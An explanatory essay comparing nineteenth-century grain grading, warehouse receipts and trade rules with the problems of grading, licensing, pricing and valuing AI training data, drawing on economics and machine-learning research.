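Suppose five cargoes arrive in a good year weighing 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 pounds a bushel, and five in a wet year weighing 55, 56, 57, 58 and 59. (These weights are invented.) With a fixed minimum of 59 pounds, one cargo fails in the good year and four in the wet year. Now suppose the minimum is instead one pound below the year's average, an allowance Liverpool used for some of its wheat. The averages are 60 and 57 pounds, so only the lightest cargo fails each year.

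London also varied its standards by shipping date. For the 1889 season, it allowed No. 1 Club Bombay wheat shipped by the end of June to contain up to 3 per cent impurities, half of which could be dirt. Wheat shipped later could contain up to 3.5 per cent, including up to 2 per cent dirt. Buyers knew the wheat would be typical of its season, but not exactly how good it would be.

Pirrong argues that each system put inspection where it was most useful. American wheat needed inspecting at the elevator, to stop the operator from returning worse grain than had been deposited, and a second inspection in Liverpool would have added cost. Bagged wheat needed only one inspection, on arrival, which also gave the shipper a reason to protect it at sea. But American exporters had no such reason once they had their certificates, and buyers constantly complained about improperly dried grain. London's resistance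 until 1898 suggests that its buyers found the arrangement less efficient than Pirrong does.

Contracts with fixed and flexible ways of describing grain were still in use side by side in 1936. *The International Grain Trade*, published that year, reproduces a Liverpool futures contract and two London contracts, one on tale quale terms and the other on "rye terms", under which the seller answered for the grain's condition on arrival.

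### Who has to agree?

Pirrong concludes that private rules work best when their benefits are spread evenly. The cases suggest a slightly narrower condition, that traders can police quality themselves if everyone whose cooperation they need gains from the rules. If any of those people would lose, the traders must be able to pay or punish them, and otherwise they need the state.

| Private scheme | Whose cooperation it needed | Did they gain? | Result |
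|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago elevator reform, 1860s | Elevator operators | No | Failed; the state took over |
| New York railcar grading, 1874 | Railroads | Yes | Lasted for decades |
| New Orleans cotton policing, 1870s | Merchants, who paid for it | Yes | Theft fell sharply |
| Liverpool cotton arbitration | Buyers and sellers | Yes | Covered most British imports |
| American grain certificates in London | British buyers | Not at first | Buyers held out until 1898 |

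London's buyers stood to lose because tale quale terms made them bear any damage at sea. No government forced them to accept these terms. Velkar reports long negotiations between the British and American exchanges, and says that certificates of moisture content helped to persuade the buyers. The certificates gave buyers some protection against damp grain, so the exporters were in effect offering compensation. Corners fit the condition less well, because the Board rarely stopped them even though it could expel the speculators who ran them.

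Most of these cases come from Pirrong, who chose them to illustrate his theory, so they are not an independent test of it. The private schemes also relied on public authority. Illinois had given the Board's inspectors legal force in 1859, and the guards in New Orleans were deputies who could make arrests.

A data standard would need the cooperation of AI laboratories and data vendors, but *Minding the Data Quality Gap* suggests that both benefit from the lack of a common measure. If that is right, they are in the same position as Chicago's grain elevator operators, and a neutral body that publishes good grades may find that no major company will use them.

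The balance can change. In Chicago in the late 1880s, federal regulation of railroad rates gave elevator operators a reason to buy and sell much more grain for themselves. After the Board closed each day, they telegraphed private bids to country elevators, so other merchants could not see what they were paying. In 1906 the Board adopted the Call Rule, which set up an auction at the end of trading and required members to pay the auction price for any grain they bought after hours.

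The operators disliked the Call Rule too, but they obeyed it because expulsion from the Board would have made every hedge more expensive. They now owned large amounts of grain and had to hedge it with futures on the Board, which had enforced higher commissions for non-members since 1901. The Board had not done this with the elevators in mind, and did not discuss the Call Rule until 1904. The federal government sued, claiming that the rule restrained trade, and in 1918 the Supreme Court upheld it.

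## How does data differ from grain?

Data is what economists call nonrival, so ten AI companies can train on the same dataset at once without using any of it up. A bushel of grain can be ground only once, so the Chicago Board of Trade's rules for grades, receipts and contracts never had to cover several millers grinding the same bushel.

### One dataset, many users

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build a model of the economy around this property. In the model, each firm's output is

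output = data^η × labour

The exponent η measures how much data matters, and its suggested value is between 0.03 and 0.10. With the same labour, a firm that gets ten times as much data produces about 7 per cent more at the lower value and 26 per cent more at the higher one.

Firms get data from their own sales, as a maker of self-driving cars learns from each mile its customers travel. They also use a bundle of data shared by other firms. Firm i's data is

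D_i = αxY_i + (1 − α)B

Here Y_i is the data from the firm's own sales, x is the fraction of it the firm may use, B is the shared bundle, and α sets the weight of the firm's own data relative to the bundle. B has no subscript because every firm uses the same bundle. If a hundred firms each contribute 1,000 records, each firm can use all 100,000, whereas a hundred farmers who each pour 1,000 bushels into a shared bin can take out only 1,000 each.

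Wide sharing therefore makes the economy more productive, though it somewhat reduces privacy. But a firm that shares its data also helps rivals displace it, so firms in the model may hoard their data. Jones and Tonetti find that output and welfare come close to their best levels if consumers own the data about themselves, because consumers would sell it to several firms. This result depends partly on the assumption that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm.

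Nonrivalry also undermines free resale, which made warehouse receipts so useful. A receipt could change hands dozens of times because each seller gave up the wheat. If a data licence allowed free resale, any customer could keep the data and sell copies in competition with the original seller. Jones and Tonetti had hoped to include competing data dealers in their model but found this impossible, because a dealer who could buy and sell at the market price would buy one copy and sell it an infinite number of times.

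Cheap copying also complicates pricing. Sellers often offer parts of a dataset, or reduced versions of it, at lower prices. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) warns that a buyer can combine several cheap products to recover the information in an expensive one, if necessary by opening several accounts. If a table of ten columns costs $1,000 and each column costs $50, a buyer can get the whole table for $500 by buying the columns separately.

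### Bins, receipts and corners

Chicago's elevators needed grades because they stored wheat in shared bins. Storing datasets separately costs very little, so data companies lack the practical pressure that made elevator operators accept grading, though they may have other reasons to accept it.

Redeeming a data licence also differs from redeeming a warehouse receipt. When a warehouse issued receipts for more wheat than it held, some holders could not collect all they were owed. A company that has sold 50 licences to a dataset can honour them all, and selling a 51st takes nothing from the other holders unless the company promised to limit the number. Illinois caught false receipts by comparing them with the grain in store. Data has no equivalent stock to check, and the comparable fraud is selling an exclusive right twice.

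The corner of June 1868 worked because only a limited amount of No. 2 wheat could reach Chicago by the end of the month. Copies of a dataset cannot run short, but its owner may be the only lawful source. If traders had promised to deliver licences to one dataset, the owner could charge them whatever it liked without first buying up the supply. A company could gain the same power over a contract that accepted several datasets by acquiring exclusive rights to all of them.

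Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most data licences are non-exclusive, but that buyers pay a premium for exclusive ones. They list News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, as exclusive.

### Inspection that gives away the goods

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. The buyer wants to examine it before paying, but once he has examined it, he already has it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that if sellers respond by hiding their information, buyers will pay only what average information is worth, so sellers of the best information leave. The average value then falls, and more sellers leave, until only worthless information remains.

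Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the data version of this problem the verification paradox. They consider it especially severe because inspecting a dataset can give the buyer a perfect copy, while inspecting a physical good gives him only knowledge of it. The dishonest samplers of New Orleans had to steal cotton a little at a time, but a dishonest data sampler could copy the whole dataset at once.

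Independent inspection, as in Chicago, would help here. A neutral inspector with no models to train could examine a dataset in confidence and publish a grade, provided buyer and seller both trusted the inspector and the grade covered what buyers needed to know.

Sellers could also offer free samples. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) model a buyer who wants to estimate a quantity and sellers whose data may be precise or noisy. Each seller decides how many free records to offer before it knows how good its data will be for that buyer. The buyer checks how widely the free records vary, then buys from the seller with the best combination of quality and cost.

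Under some conditions no seller offers a sample, even when there are many sellers. A sample exposes noisy data, and it can also hurt a seller whose data is precise, because the buyer then needs fewer records. If the buyer comes to believe that a seller's typical error is half as large, it buys half as many records at the same cost. But under any given conditions, adding enough competitors makes every seller offer the largest sample allowed, since a seller that offers less will probably lose to a rival that looks better. The model assumes that sellers cannot pick out their best records for the sample, whereas English grain buyers in the eighteenth century accused dealers of picking out their best grain.

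Secure hardware is another way around the paradox. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that can run a program without revealing its contents. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes letting AI agents bargain inside one. Suppose an invention is worth $100 if an investor backs it and $40 if the inventor develops it alone (invented figures). Without protection, the investor could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing and earns $40. Inside the sealed environment, the agents can examine the invention and split the extra $60 equally, which gives the inventor $70 and the investor $30. If they fail to agree, the program deletes everything.

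Sealed hardware can be hacked, so in the model it protects a secret only if the secret is worth less than a certain amount. This limit rises with the number of hardware providers who would have to collude, the chance of catching them and the penalty they would face. A very valuable dataset might be worth more than the limit.

The agents must also be willing to reveal what they know. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models try to sell inventions and scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the models were told that the environment was not secure, and 0.45 when they were told it was. A successful security check raised it only to 0.47, and a failed one cut it to 0.09. After the successful check, seven models revealed more and three revealed less. The study simulated the hardware and used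 inventions instead of datasets, but the models were far more cautious than the theory assumes.

### Whose data is it?

A grain inspector could not tell who owned the wheat, which is why holders needed receipts. Ownership is even harder to establish for data because thousands of writers, photographers or patients can have claims on one dataset. *Markets for data* (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, 2020) points out that even the seller may not know whether a sale is legal. Copyright often protects the arrangement of a database but not the facts in it, and once someone has rearranged the numbers, their source may be impossible to trace. When a company merges data collected under different contracts and national laws, nobody may be able to say what rights apply to the result.

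Traders therefore rely on provenance instead of checking quality or legality directly. They ask where the data came from and who will answer for it, much as Buffalo's traders named the origin of their grain instead of its grade. But provenance is usually shallow, according to Koutroumpis and colleagues. The seller states it, and the record is lost once the data leaves the seller's control. Sellers may also want to keep it short, because a full account could reveal trade secrets, poor quality or the identities of people in the data.

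*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3 per cent of chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Share-alike terms, which require anything derived from a work to carry the same terms, reached the application in only 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 95.1 per cent for permissive licences, which allow almost any use. One popular language model carries a permissive label although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

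When elevator operators mixed Rejected wheat into No. 2, the blend still met the standard, but attaching a new licence to data does not grant permission that the original owner never gave. For example, Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

The labels are often weak evidence even before anyone changes them. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 per cent of datasets with permissive labels lacked the licence text those licences require. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) found that 66 per cent of the licences it analysed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen.

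These audits cover openly shared data, and the study of chains could include only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. A company that licenses an archive directly from a newspaper still depends on the newspaper having the rights it sells, but it is in a better position than someone who downloads a file with a label, because it knows whom to sue if those rights are missing.

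### Two buyers, two rankings

A grade ranks goods on one scale for everyone, but the value of data depends on what the buyer already has and wants to do with it. If a buyer holds data S, and v(S) is what that data is worth to the buyer, then a new dataset D is worth

v(S with D) − v(S)

Suppose two firms make software that reads medical scans. For both, a collection's value in millions of dollars is the square root of its number of X-rays, in thousands, plus the square root of its number of MRI scans, in thousands. In this invented formula, each extra scan of a kind adds less than the one before, as usually happens in training. The first firm has 16,000 X-rays and the second has 16,000 MRI scans. A seller offers both firms a set of 9,000 X-rays and a set of 9,000 MRI scans.

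| | Firm with X-rays | Firm with MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what it has | $4 million | $4 million |
| Value after adding the X-ray set | $5 million | $7 million |
| Value after adding the MRI set | $7 million | $5 million |
| Worth of the X-ray set | $1 million | $3 million |
| Worth of the MRI set | $3 million | $1 million |

The firms rank the two sets in opposite orders even if both are flawless, so no single quality scale can suit both firms. At $2 million a set, each firm would buy only the set the other did not want. A second copy of the same set would be worth nothing to either firm, while a merchant's second 5,000 bushels of wheat were worth about as much as the first. This is a problem for futures contracts as well as for grades, because buying ten contracts for the same data makes little sense.

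Buyers who value data differently may still face one price. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) describes AI companies whose classifiers, programs that sort safe responses from harmful ones, are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Given 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, one classifier wrongly flags 20 safe ones and misses 40 harmful ones, while another wrongly flags 16 and misses 44. The seller would like to offer each company a different dataset at a different price.

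But companies can change how they combine new data with their own. The dataset meant for the second company corrects every missed harmful response but only 55 per cent of the wrongly flagged safe ones. The first company could buy it and set its own classifier to flag nothing. Its only mistakes would then be missed harmful responses, all of which the dataset corrects, so its accuracy would rise to 100 per cent. Under certain conditions, the seller does best to offer everyone the complete dataset at one price. This is an argument for standard prices, but the model has only one seller, and a uniform price for one dataset does not make it interchangeable with another.

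Secure computation could replace the grade with a private measurement for each buyer. *SecDVA* (2026) describes a way to calculate how much a seller's data would improve the buyer's model on the buyer's own test, without either side handing over its files. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani, 2025) produces a similar score in under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are small compared with leading language models. *ZK-Value* (2026) lets a marketplace prove that its scores match the datasets the sellers committed to, but not that the sellers had the right to sell them. These methods make inspection safer, but a score calculated for one buyer is of little use to the next, whereas Chicago's grades saved work because one inspection served everyone.

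### Wheat varied too

A supporter of the grain precedent can reply that wheat also varied in many ways and was worth more to some millers than to others. Bread flour needs hard wheat and pastry flour needs soft wheat, and a miller short of one kind would have paid more for it than a miller with a full bin. Chicago dealt with this by separating winter wheat from spring wheat and grading each. Data traders could likewise separate X-rays from MRI scans and grade each for qualities every buyer wants, such as correct labels, readable files and few duplicates.

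This answer works well for defects but less well for overlap. Heavier wheat gave any miller more flour, but a flawless set of X-rays is worth little to a firm that already has most of them.

Resale also protected grain buyers. A merchant could sell his wheat at the market price, so it hardly mattered whether he had any use for it himself. A data buyer that is not allowed to resell lacks this protection, so what it should pay depends on its own use of the data.

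### Data that spoils without changing

Stored wheat could heat or grow mould, but if it was dry, one buyer's purchase did not make the rest worse. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that data can lose value through use even though using it does not consume it. It goes out of date, attackers add misleading examples, and an exclusive advantage disappears as more companies get access. They do not measure these losses, which probably vary greatly between kinds of data. Koutroumpis and colleagues note that some financial data loses much of its value within minutes.

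Leakage is especially dangerous for the questions companies use to test models. Suppose a model can solve 600 of 1,000 test questions. If 200 of the others leak into its training data and it memorises the answers, it scores 800 without becoming more capable. The test loses much of its value, although the questions have not changed.

Storage and outbound inspection are harder for data that loses value when it leaks, such as a test. A merchant could store wheat from October to March, and an inspector could check in spring whether it still met its grade. An inspector could not tell from the test itself whether it had leaked. The inspector would need to know who else had seen it, so a grade for such data would need a date and a record of access.

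### Large markets or safe ones

Koutroumpis and colleagues compare four ways of organising a data market, using criteria from the economist Alvin Roth. A market needs enough traders on both sides and must be safe, meaning traders cannot profit by misleading each other or breaking the terms.

| Design | Example | Liquidity | Cost of dealing | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one buyer | Acxiom, a consumer data broker | Low | High | High |
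| One seller, many buyers | Twitter's data feed | High | Low | Low |
| Many sellers, one buyer | Waze, Google's traffic app | High | Low | Varies |
| Many sellers, many buyers | No lasting legal example | High in principle | Low | Low |

The Board of Trade was a market of many sellers and many buyers. This is the only design for a data market of which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found no lasting legal example. Microsoft ran one for seven years before closing it in 2017, and the only thriving examples were on the dark web. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most deals for AI training data since 2017 have been between one seller and one buyer.

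Unlike a farmer selling wheat to a miller, a data seller cares what the buyer does with the product after paying for it, because the buyer may pass on copies or use the data in ways that make it less valuable to everyone else. Chicago's clearing house let traders trade without checking who was on the other side of a contract, but a data seller usually still needs to know who the buyer is.

Koutroumpis and colleagues see more promise in closed groups. British insurers, for example, pool records of fraudulent claims in a register open only to members of their association. Shared digital ledgers could record provenance automatically, but they cannot stop a buyer from copying the data and reselling it.

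### Standardising the right to use data

Traders could instead standardise the right to use data and leave the contents as varied as before. Patents already share a legal form although the inventions they cover differ. Koutroumpis and colleagues think this makes patents easier for an intermediary to check. But they also cite research finding that open patent marketplaces attract weak patents unless someone screens them, and that screening is burdensome.

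A uniform right could still make some data easier to trade. If the owner of an archive issued exactly 100 licences and let holders resell them after deleting their copies, the licences would be scarce and interchangeable, as long as someone could check the deletions. The terms would also have to cover models, since a holder could train a model on the archive, sell the licence and keep the model. Even then, a licence to this archive could not replace a licence to a different one.

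## Can datasets be graded and valued?

A Chicago merchant could order No. 2 spring wheat by telegraph because an inspector had checked it against published limits. Several organisations publish standards for describing datasets, but none of the main ones sorts datasets into grades that a buyer could trust without inspecting the data. Methods for valuing datasets are more developed. Researchers can estimate how much a dataset improves a given model, some sellers quote prices per song or per minute of video, and accountants have rules for recording data as an asset. These methods measure different things, so the same dataset can have several values.

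### Descriptions without grades

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. The dataset's creator would explain why and how the data was collected, what it contains and which uses suit it. Another group proposed a "nutrition label" for datasets in the same year. Both formats describe a dataset, but neither sets a minimum standard that it must meet.

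Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts such a description into a form that software can read. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, a description, a web address, a licence, a creator, a publication date and details of the files. A publisher can add a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. A buyer can recalculate the code to confirm that the file is exactly the one described. In this respect Croissant is stricter than the Chicago grain system, in which a warehouse receipt could not guarantee delivery of the original wheat. However, a matching checksum does not show that the data are accurate.

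Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, can also record a dataset's provenance and permitted uses, so an AI agent can check whether the terms allow its intended use. The agent can check only what the publisher entered, and earlier audits found that many licence labels on Hugging Face were wrong.

Croissant is by far the most widely used of these schemes. MLCommons counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant descriptions, and the Open Data Institute puts the number at more than 800,000 on Hugging Face alone. A repository can generate the description from documentation it already holds, so these totals are not evidence that anyone inspected the datasets.

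The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has concentrated on provenance. Its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protections, date, type, method of creation, intended use and lineage (the earlier data it came from). According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of the alliance's affiliates, including Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote the version published in July 2024. OASIS (2026), a standards body, approved a draft of its own version for public review in May. A company can use these standards to decide whether it may lawfully train on a dataset, but they do not rank one lawful dataset above another.

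Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259, an international standard series on data quality, lists 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity and relevance (ISO, 2024). It gives measures for them and guidance on reporting the results. It does not combine them into classes with minimum scores, which would be difficult because relevance can be judged only for a particular task.

Part 3 covers how an organisation manages data quality, and ISO says it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". An outside auditor can certify an organisation under it. In November 2025, SGS, which began in the 1870s by inspecting grain shipments, announced such a certificate for AI Clearing, a company that uses AI to analyse infrastructure projects (*World's First ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification for AI Data Quality Management*, 2025). SGS's auditors reviewed how AI Clearing acquires,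 labels and traces its data, so the certificate covers the company's procedures and not any dataset, whereas the Board of Trade's grades applied to the wheat itself.

South Korea comes closer to inspecting the data itself. Under a data industry law that took effect in 2022, certification bodies check data for errors, as well as the systems for managing it, against standards such as accuracy and consistency, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Launches Full-Scale Data Quality Certification System*. Such a certificate could work like a single pass grade. But the state auditor still found duplication and quality gaps in the government's own training-data projects, on which the science ministry had spent more than 1.6 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication, quality gaps, audit finds* (2026).

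### What would an inspector measure?

Inspecting a dataset thoroughly takes a lot of skilled work. SWE-bench, a test of programming ability, began with 2,294 tasks that researchers had checked only automatically. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* reports that OpenAI hired 93 software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task. The cleaned version left out 78 per cent of the original tasks. A later study found that 60 per cent of the remaining tasks gave away the solution or hinted at it.

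A single error rate can also hide faults concentrated in one part of a dataset. Independent researchers found faults in 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, but in 57 per cent of its virology questions. An inspector who graded the whole set on its average would pass it, yet a buyer who wanted it for virology would get mostly faulty questions. Grain elevator operators exploited the same weakness when they mixed light wheat with heavy wheat so that the blend met the minimum weight.

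*Minding the Data Quality Gap* suggests a measure that Marc Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, which could apply to any kind of data. A model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls during training, and epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is small for random noise, because the loss hardly falls, and for a string of alternating zeros and ones, because the loss collapses at once. It is large for well-written program code, because the loss falls gradually as the model picks up one pattern after another. An inspector could calculate the score with a small model on one graphics processor.

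Finzi's group tested epiplexity by training models on the same chess games, with the moves placed either before or after the final position. The arrangement with higher epiplexity also produced models that did better on later tasks. This supports the measure as a predictor, but it also means that the same games can receive different grades depending on their arrangement. Epiplexity also does not measure truth, since a large set of fluent, consistent but wrong medical answers would contain plenty of structure for a model to learn.

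### Dividing the credit among datasets

A buyer can train a model on the data and test it, which avoids having to define quality. Ideally the test score would reflect the best possible use of the data, but *SecDVA* points out that finding that use is usually intractable, so an assessor has to choose one training method.

When a model trains on several datasets, someone must also decide how much of the improvement each one caused. The usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group of players. It is the average amount that a dataset adds, taken over every order in which the datasets could join the training set. For dataset i among n datasets,

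φ(i) = sum over S of [v(S with i) − v(S)] / [n × C(n − 1, |S|)]

Here S runs through every possible group of the other datasets, including the empty group. v(S) is the model's score after training on that group, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of groups the same size as S. The formula gives the value of a single data point if each "dataset" contains one record.

Suppose a buyer could raise a model's test score by 12 points with dataset A alone, 9 with B alone or 6 with C alone. A and B overlap, so together they add only 15. C overlaps with neither, and all three add 21.

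| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The three values add up to 21, so a buyer with $21,000 to divide could pay $9,000 for A and $6,000 each for B and C. A simpler method, called leave-one-out, measures how far the score would drop if the buyer removed each dataset from the full set. It gives A and C 6 points each and B only 3. C is therefore worth twice as much as B by this standard method, but the same as B by the first one.

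If a fourth seller offers an exact copy of A, the copy adds no new information, but the Shapley values change to 5 for each copy of A, 5 for B and 6 for C. C now ranks first, although none of the original datasets has changed. The grade of a carload of wheat, by contrast, did not depend on what else had arrived that day. A's owner could also gain by submitting the copy himself under a false name, because he would then collect 10 points' worth of payment instead of 9.

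### Faster scores, and doubts about them

Three datasets can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and each further dataset doubles the number, so twenty can form more than a million. An exact calculation would require training a model for each group, which is infeasible for a collection with millions of records.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the standard shortcut. A computer draws random orders, adds the data one piece at a time and records how much each piece helps. Later pieces usually help less, so once the improvement becomes negligible, the computer stops and counts the remaining pieces as zero.

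Newer methods avoid most of the retraining. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) presents a method that assigns credit while the model is training. On GPT2-small, a small language model, the simpler version of the method took barely longer than ordinary training, and the version that included more of the interactions took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation.

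*Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (Zeng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring whole datasets for a developer who is adapting a finished model to a task. The method represents each dataset by the direction in which it would push the model. In one example, the ideal push is (1, 1), two identical datasets each push the model by (1, 0.1), and a third pushes it by (0, 1). If the developer scores each dataset separately, by multiplying its numbers by those of the ideal push and adding the results, the identical datasets get 1.1 each and the third gets 1.0, so a developer who could afford two would buy the same data twice. The method instead scores all three together and penalises overlap, so it selects one of the pair plus the third, which can be combined to match the ideal push exactly. It performed about as well as methods that retrain the model many times, in less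 than a hundredth of the running time.

Valuing data requires judgement, however fast the calculation. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, consider a company that fits an ordinary regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records and wants to credit each record. The Shapley formula requires a score for every group of records, but the regression has no unique solution for groups of fewer than 100. The analyst could use another kind of regression for small groups or treat them as worthless. Both choices are defensible and leave the company's model unchanged, but the choice can shift credit from one record to another. One published software package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default, which a user might never notice.

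Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest assessor could search such choices for the one that most favours a particular contributor. A seller or buyer who runs the valuation therefore has much the same opportunity as an elevator operator who employed his own grain inspectors. A neutral assessor would have no motive to cheat, but would still have to choose a valuation rule and justify it.

### Do scores hold for another model?

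A score would save little work if every buyer had to repeat the valuation on their own model. Several research teams have tested whether results from one model predict results on another. Most used small models to predict which data would be best for a larger one, because AI developers already choose their data this way.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 collections of training text and trained models of 14 sizes on each, three times over, for a total of 1,050 models. They then checked, for every pair of collections, whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. The better collection at 150 million parameters was also the better one at one billion in about 80 per cent of the 300 pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

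The accuracy of these forecasts also depended on the test. Large models' results on an easy science exam could be predicted from small models using a hundred-thousandth of the computing, but their results on a set of yes-or-no reading questions were almost unpredictable until the large models were partly trained.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared models of 57 million and 760 million parameters across ten sets of training data. The smaller models used 175 times less computing, yet changing the data affected both sizes in very similar ways on four of six tests. The match was weaker on the other two, which used factual and reading questions.

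A small change in the training procedure can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small model on a well-known collection of web text and on a version with more of the duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one learning rate, which sets how far the model adjusts at each step, but the version with fewer duplicates gave better results at a slightly higher rate. Practitioners commonly use both rates.

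Wang and colleagues propose training the comparison model with a much lower learning rate. They tested 23 collections of text and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. With the lower rate, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of a different design and eight times the size. An inspector who published a fixed procedure like this one could probably rank collections for many buyers at once.

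The evidence is weaker for the adaptation stage, where developers buy much of their specialised data. Zeng and colleagues scored seven instruction datasets on a model with one billion parameters and used the scores to choose data for larger models, up to 70 billion. Correcting the scores for overlap improved the results on every model, but by only 0.36 to 2.04 points. In another experiment, they trained a model on Danish plus each of the 56 possible trios from eight other languages and compared the results with the predictions of four scoring methods. Three of the methods' predictions showed no reliable relationship with the results. The best method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the results and identified four of the ten best trios, compared with about two expected by chance.

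### Do they hold for another task?

Dataset scores carry over less well to a new task than to a new model. Zeng and colleagues state that their scores rank datasets only for one task and setting, and they do not assume that absolute prices transfer. In one test they adapted a model to Chinese. Adding English, Swedish, Russian and Spanish data raised its result on a general knowledge exam from 50.51 to 50.64, and adding four South Indian languages as well lowered it to 50.49. These differences are tiny and may be partly noise, although the scores had predicted their direction. A company building an assistant for Tamil speakers would value the Tamil data differently.

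A collection could still earn a separate grade for each purpose, perhaps first class for general English and third class for mathematics. Buyers with the same purpose could then share one measurement if they started from similar data. That condition matters because Magnusson's and Wang's teams trained each model in their experiments from scratch on a single collection, whereas a real buyer adds new data to what it already has. Their target models also had about a billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

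### Prices per book, song and minute

Buyers and sellers agree on prices even though these problems are unsolved. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals from 2020 to 2025, and five of them yield a price per unit.

| Unit | Price | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Book | $5,000 | Non-fiction titles from HarperCollins to Microsoft |
| Image | 2–4 cents | About 200 million stock images from Freepik |
| Music track | €0.30–€2.00 | Independent labels to European music-AI companies |
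| Minute of video | $1–$4 | Unpublished footage, in two sets of deals |

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that this kind of pricing prevails where units are distinct, their value is fairly consistent, and a publisher or platform can sell for many creators at once. The prices show that a seller can quote a standard rate for goods as varied as songs, but they vary much more than grain prices. The most expensive track cost nearly seven times as much as the cheapest, while No. 2 wheat sold for about 5 per cent less than No. 1.

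The gap between €0.30 and €2.00 is weak evidence of a difference in quality, because the contracts may also have differed in volume, duration or permitted use. The single price for books is no better as evidence of uniform quality, since Chicago's buyers once paid nearly the same for clean and dirty wheat. A flat $5,000 for every title might mean that the books are equally useful for training, or that neither side had a good way to tell which were more useful.

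Comparing prices across kinds of data is even less informative. A minute of film at 24 frames a second contains 1,440 images, so the video prices come to between 0.07 and 0.28 cents a frame, a small fraction of the price of a stock photograph. The difference mostly reflects the choice of unit, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

In most of the other deals, the buyer pays a lump sum for access. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, for example, combines cash with credits for OpenAI's services, so even the total is hard to interpret. A few entries are purchases of companies or stakes in them, rather than of data. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which labels data, and Salesforce paid about $8 billion for Informatica, a software company. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas consider the list incomplete but representative, though this is hard to check because most deals are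 private.

The price of a licence also differs from the price of an asset. A merchant who sold 1,000 bushels of wheat at $1.00 a bushel could earn nothing more from that wheat. Reddit receives about $60 million a year from Google under a non-exclusive licence, so it can license the same posts to others. To value the whole archive, an appraiser would have to forecast how many other buyers will license it, what they will pay and for how long.

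### Data in the accounts

Company accountants have mostly avoided such forecasts by valuing data at cost. China's finance ministry issued rules in 2023 that let companies recognise data resources in their accounts from 1 January 2024, if the data meets the usual tests for an asset. Companies can record data for their own use as an intangible asset and data they hold for sale as inventory. They record both at cost, which can include the expense of buying, cleaning and labelling the data. They cannot add costs that they had already charged against profits before the rules took effect.

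Suppose two Chinese companies hold identical traffic records, and a customer would pay the same for either copy. One company spent 10 million yuan collecting the records in 2022 and charged the whole amount against that year's profits. The other bought its copy for 10 million yuan in 2025 to use in its own business. The first company's balance sheet shows nothing for the records, while the second's shows 10 million yuan before any write-downs.

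The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the international standard behind GDP figures, in March 2025. The previous edition, from 2008, counted databases as assets but left out the value of the information in them. The 2025 edition treats data as a produced asset if its owner uses it in production for more than a year. Companies make most of their data for themselves and never sell it, so it usually has no market price. National statisticians therefore estimate its value by adding up what it cost to produce, including wages and the use of equipment.

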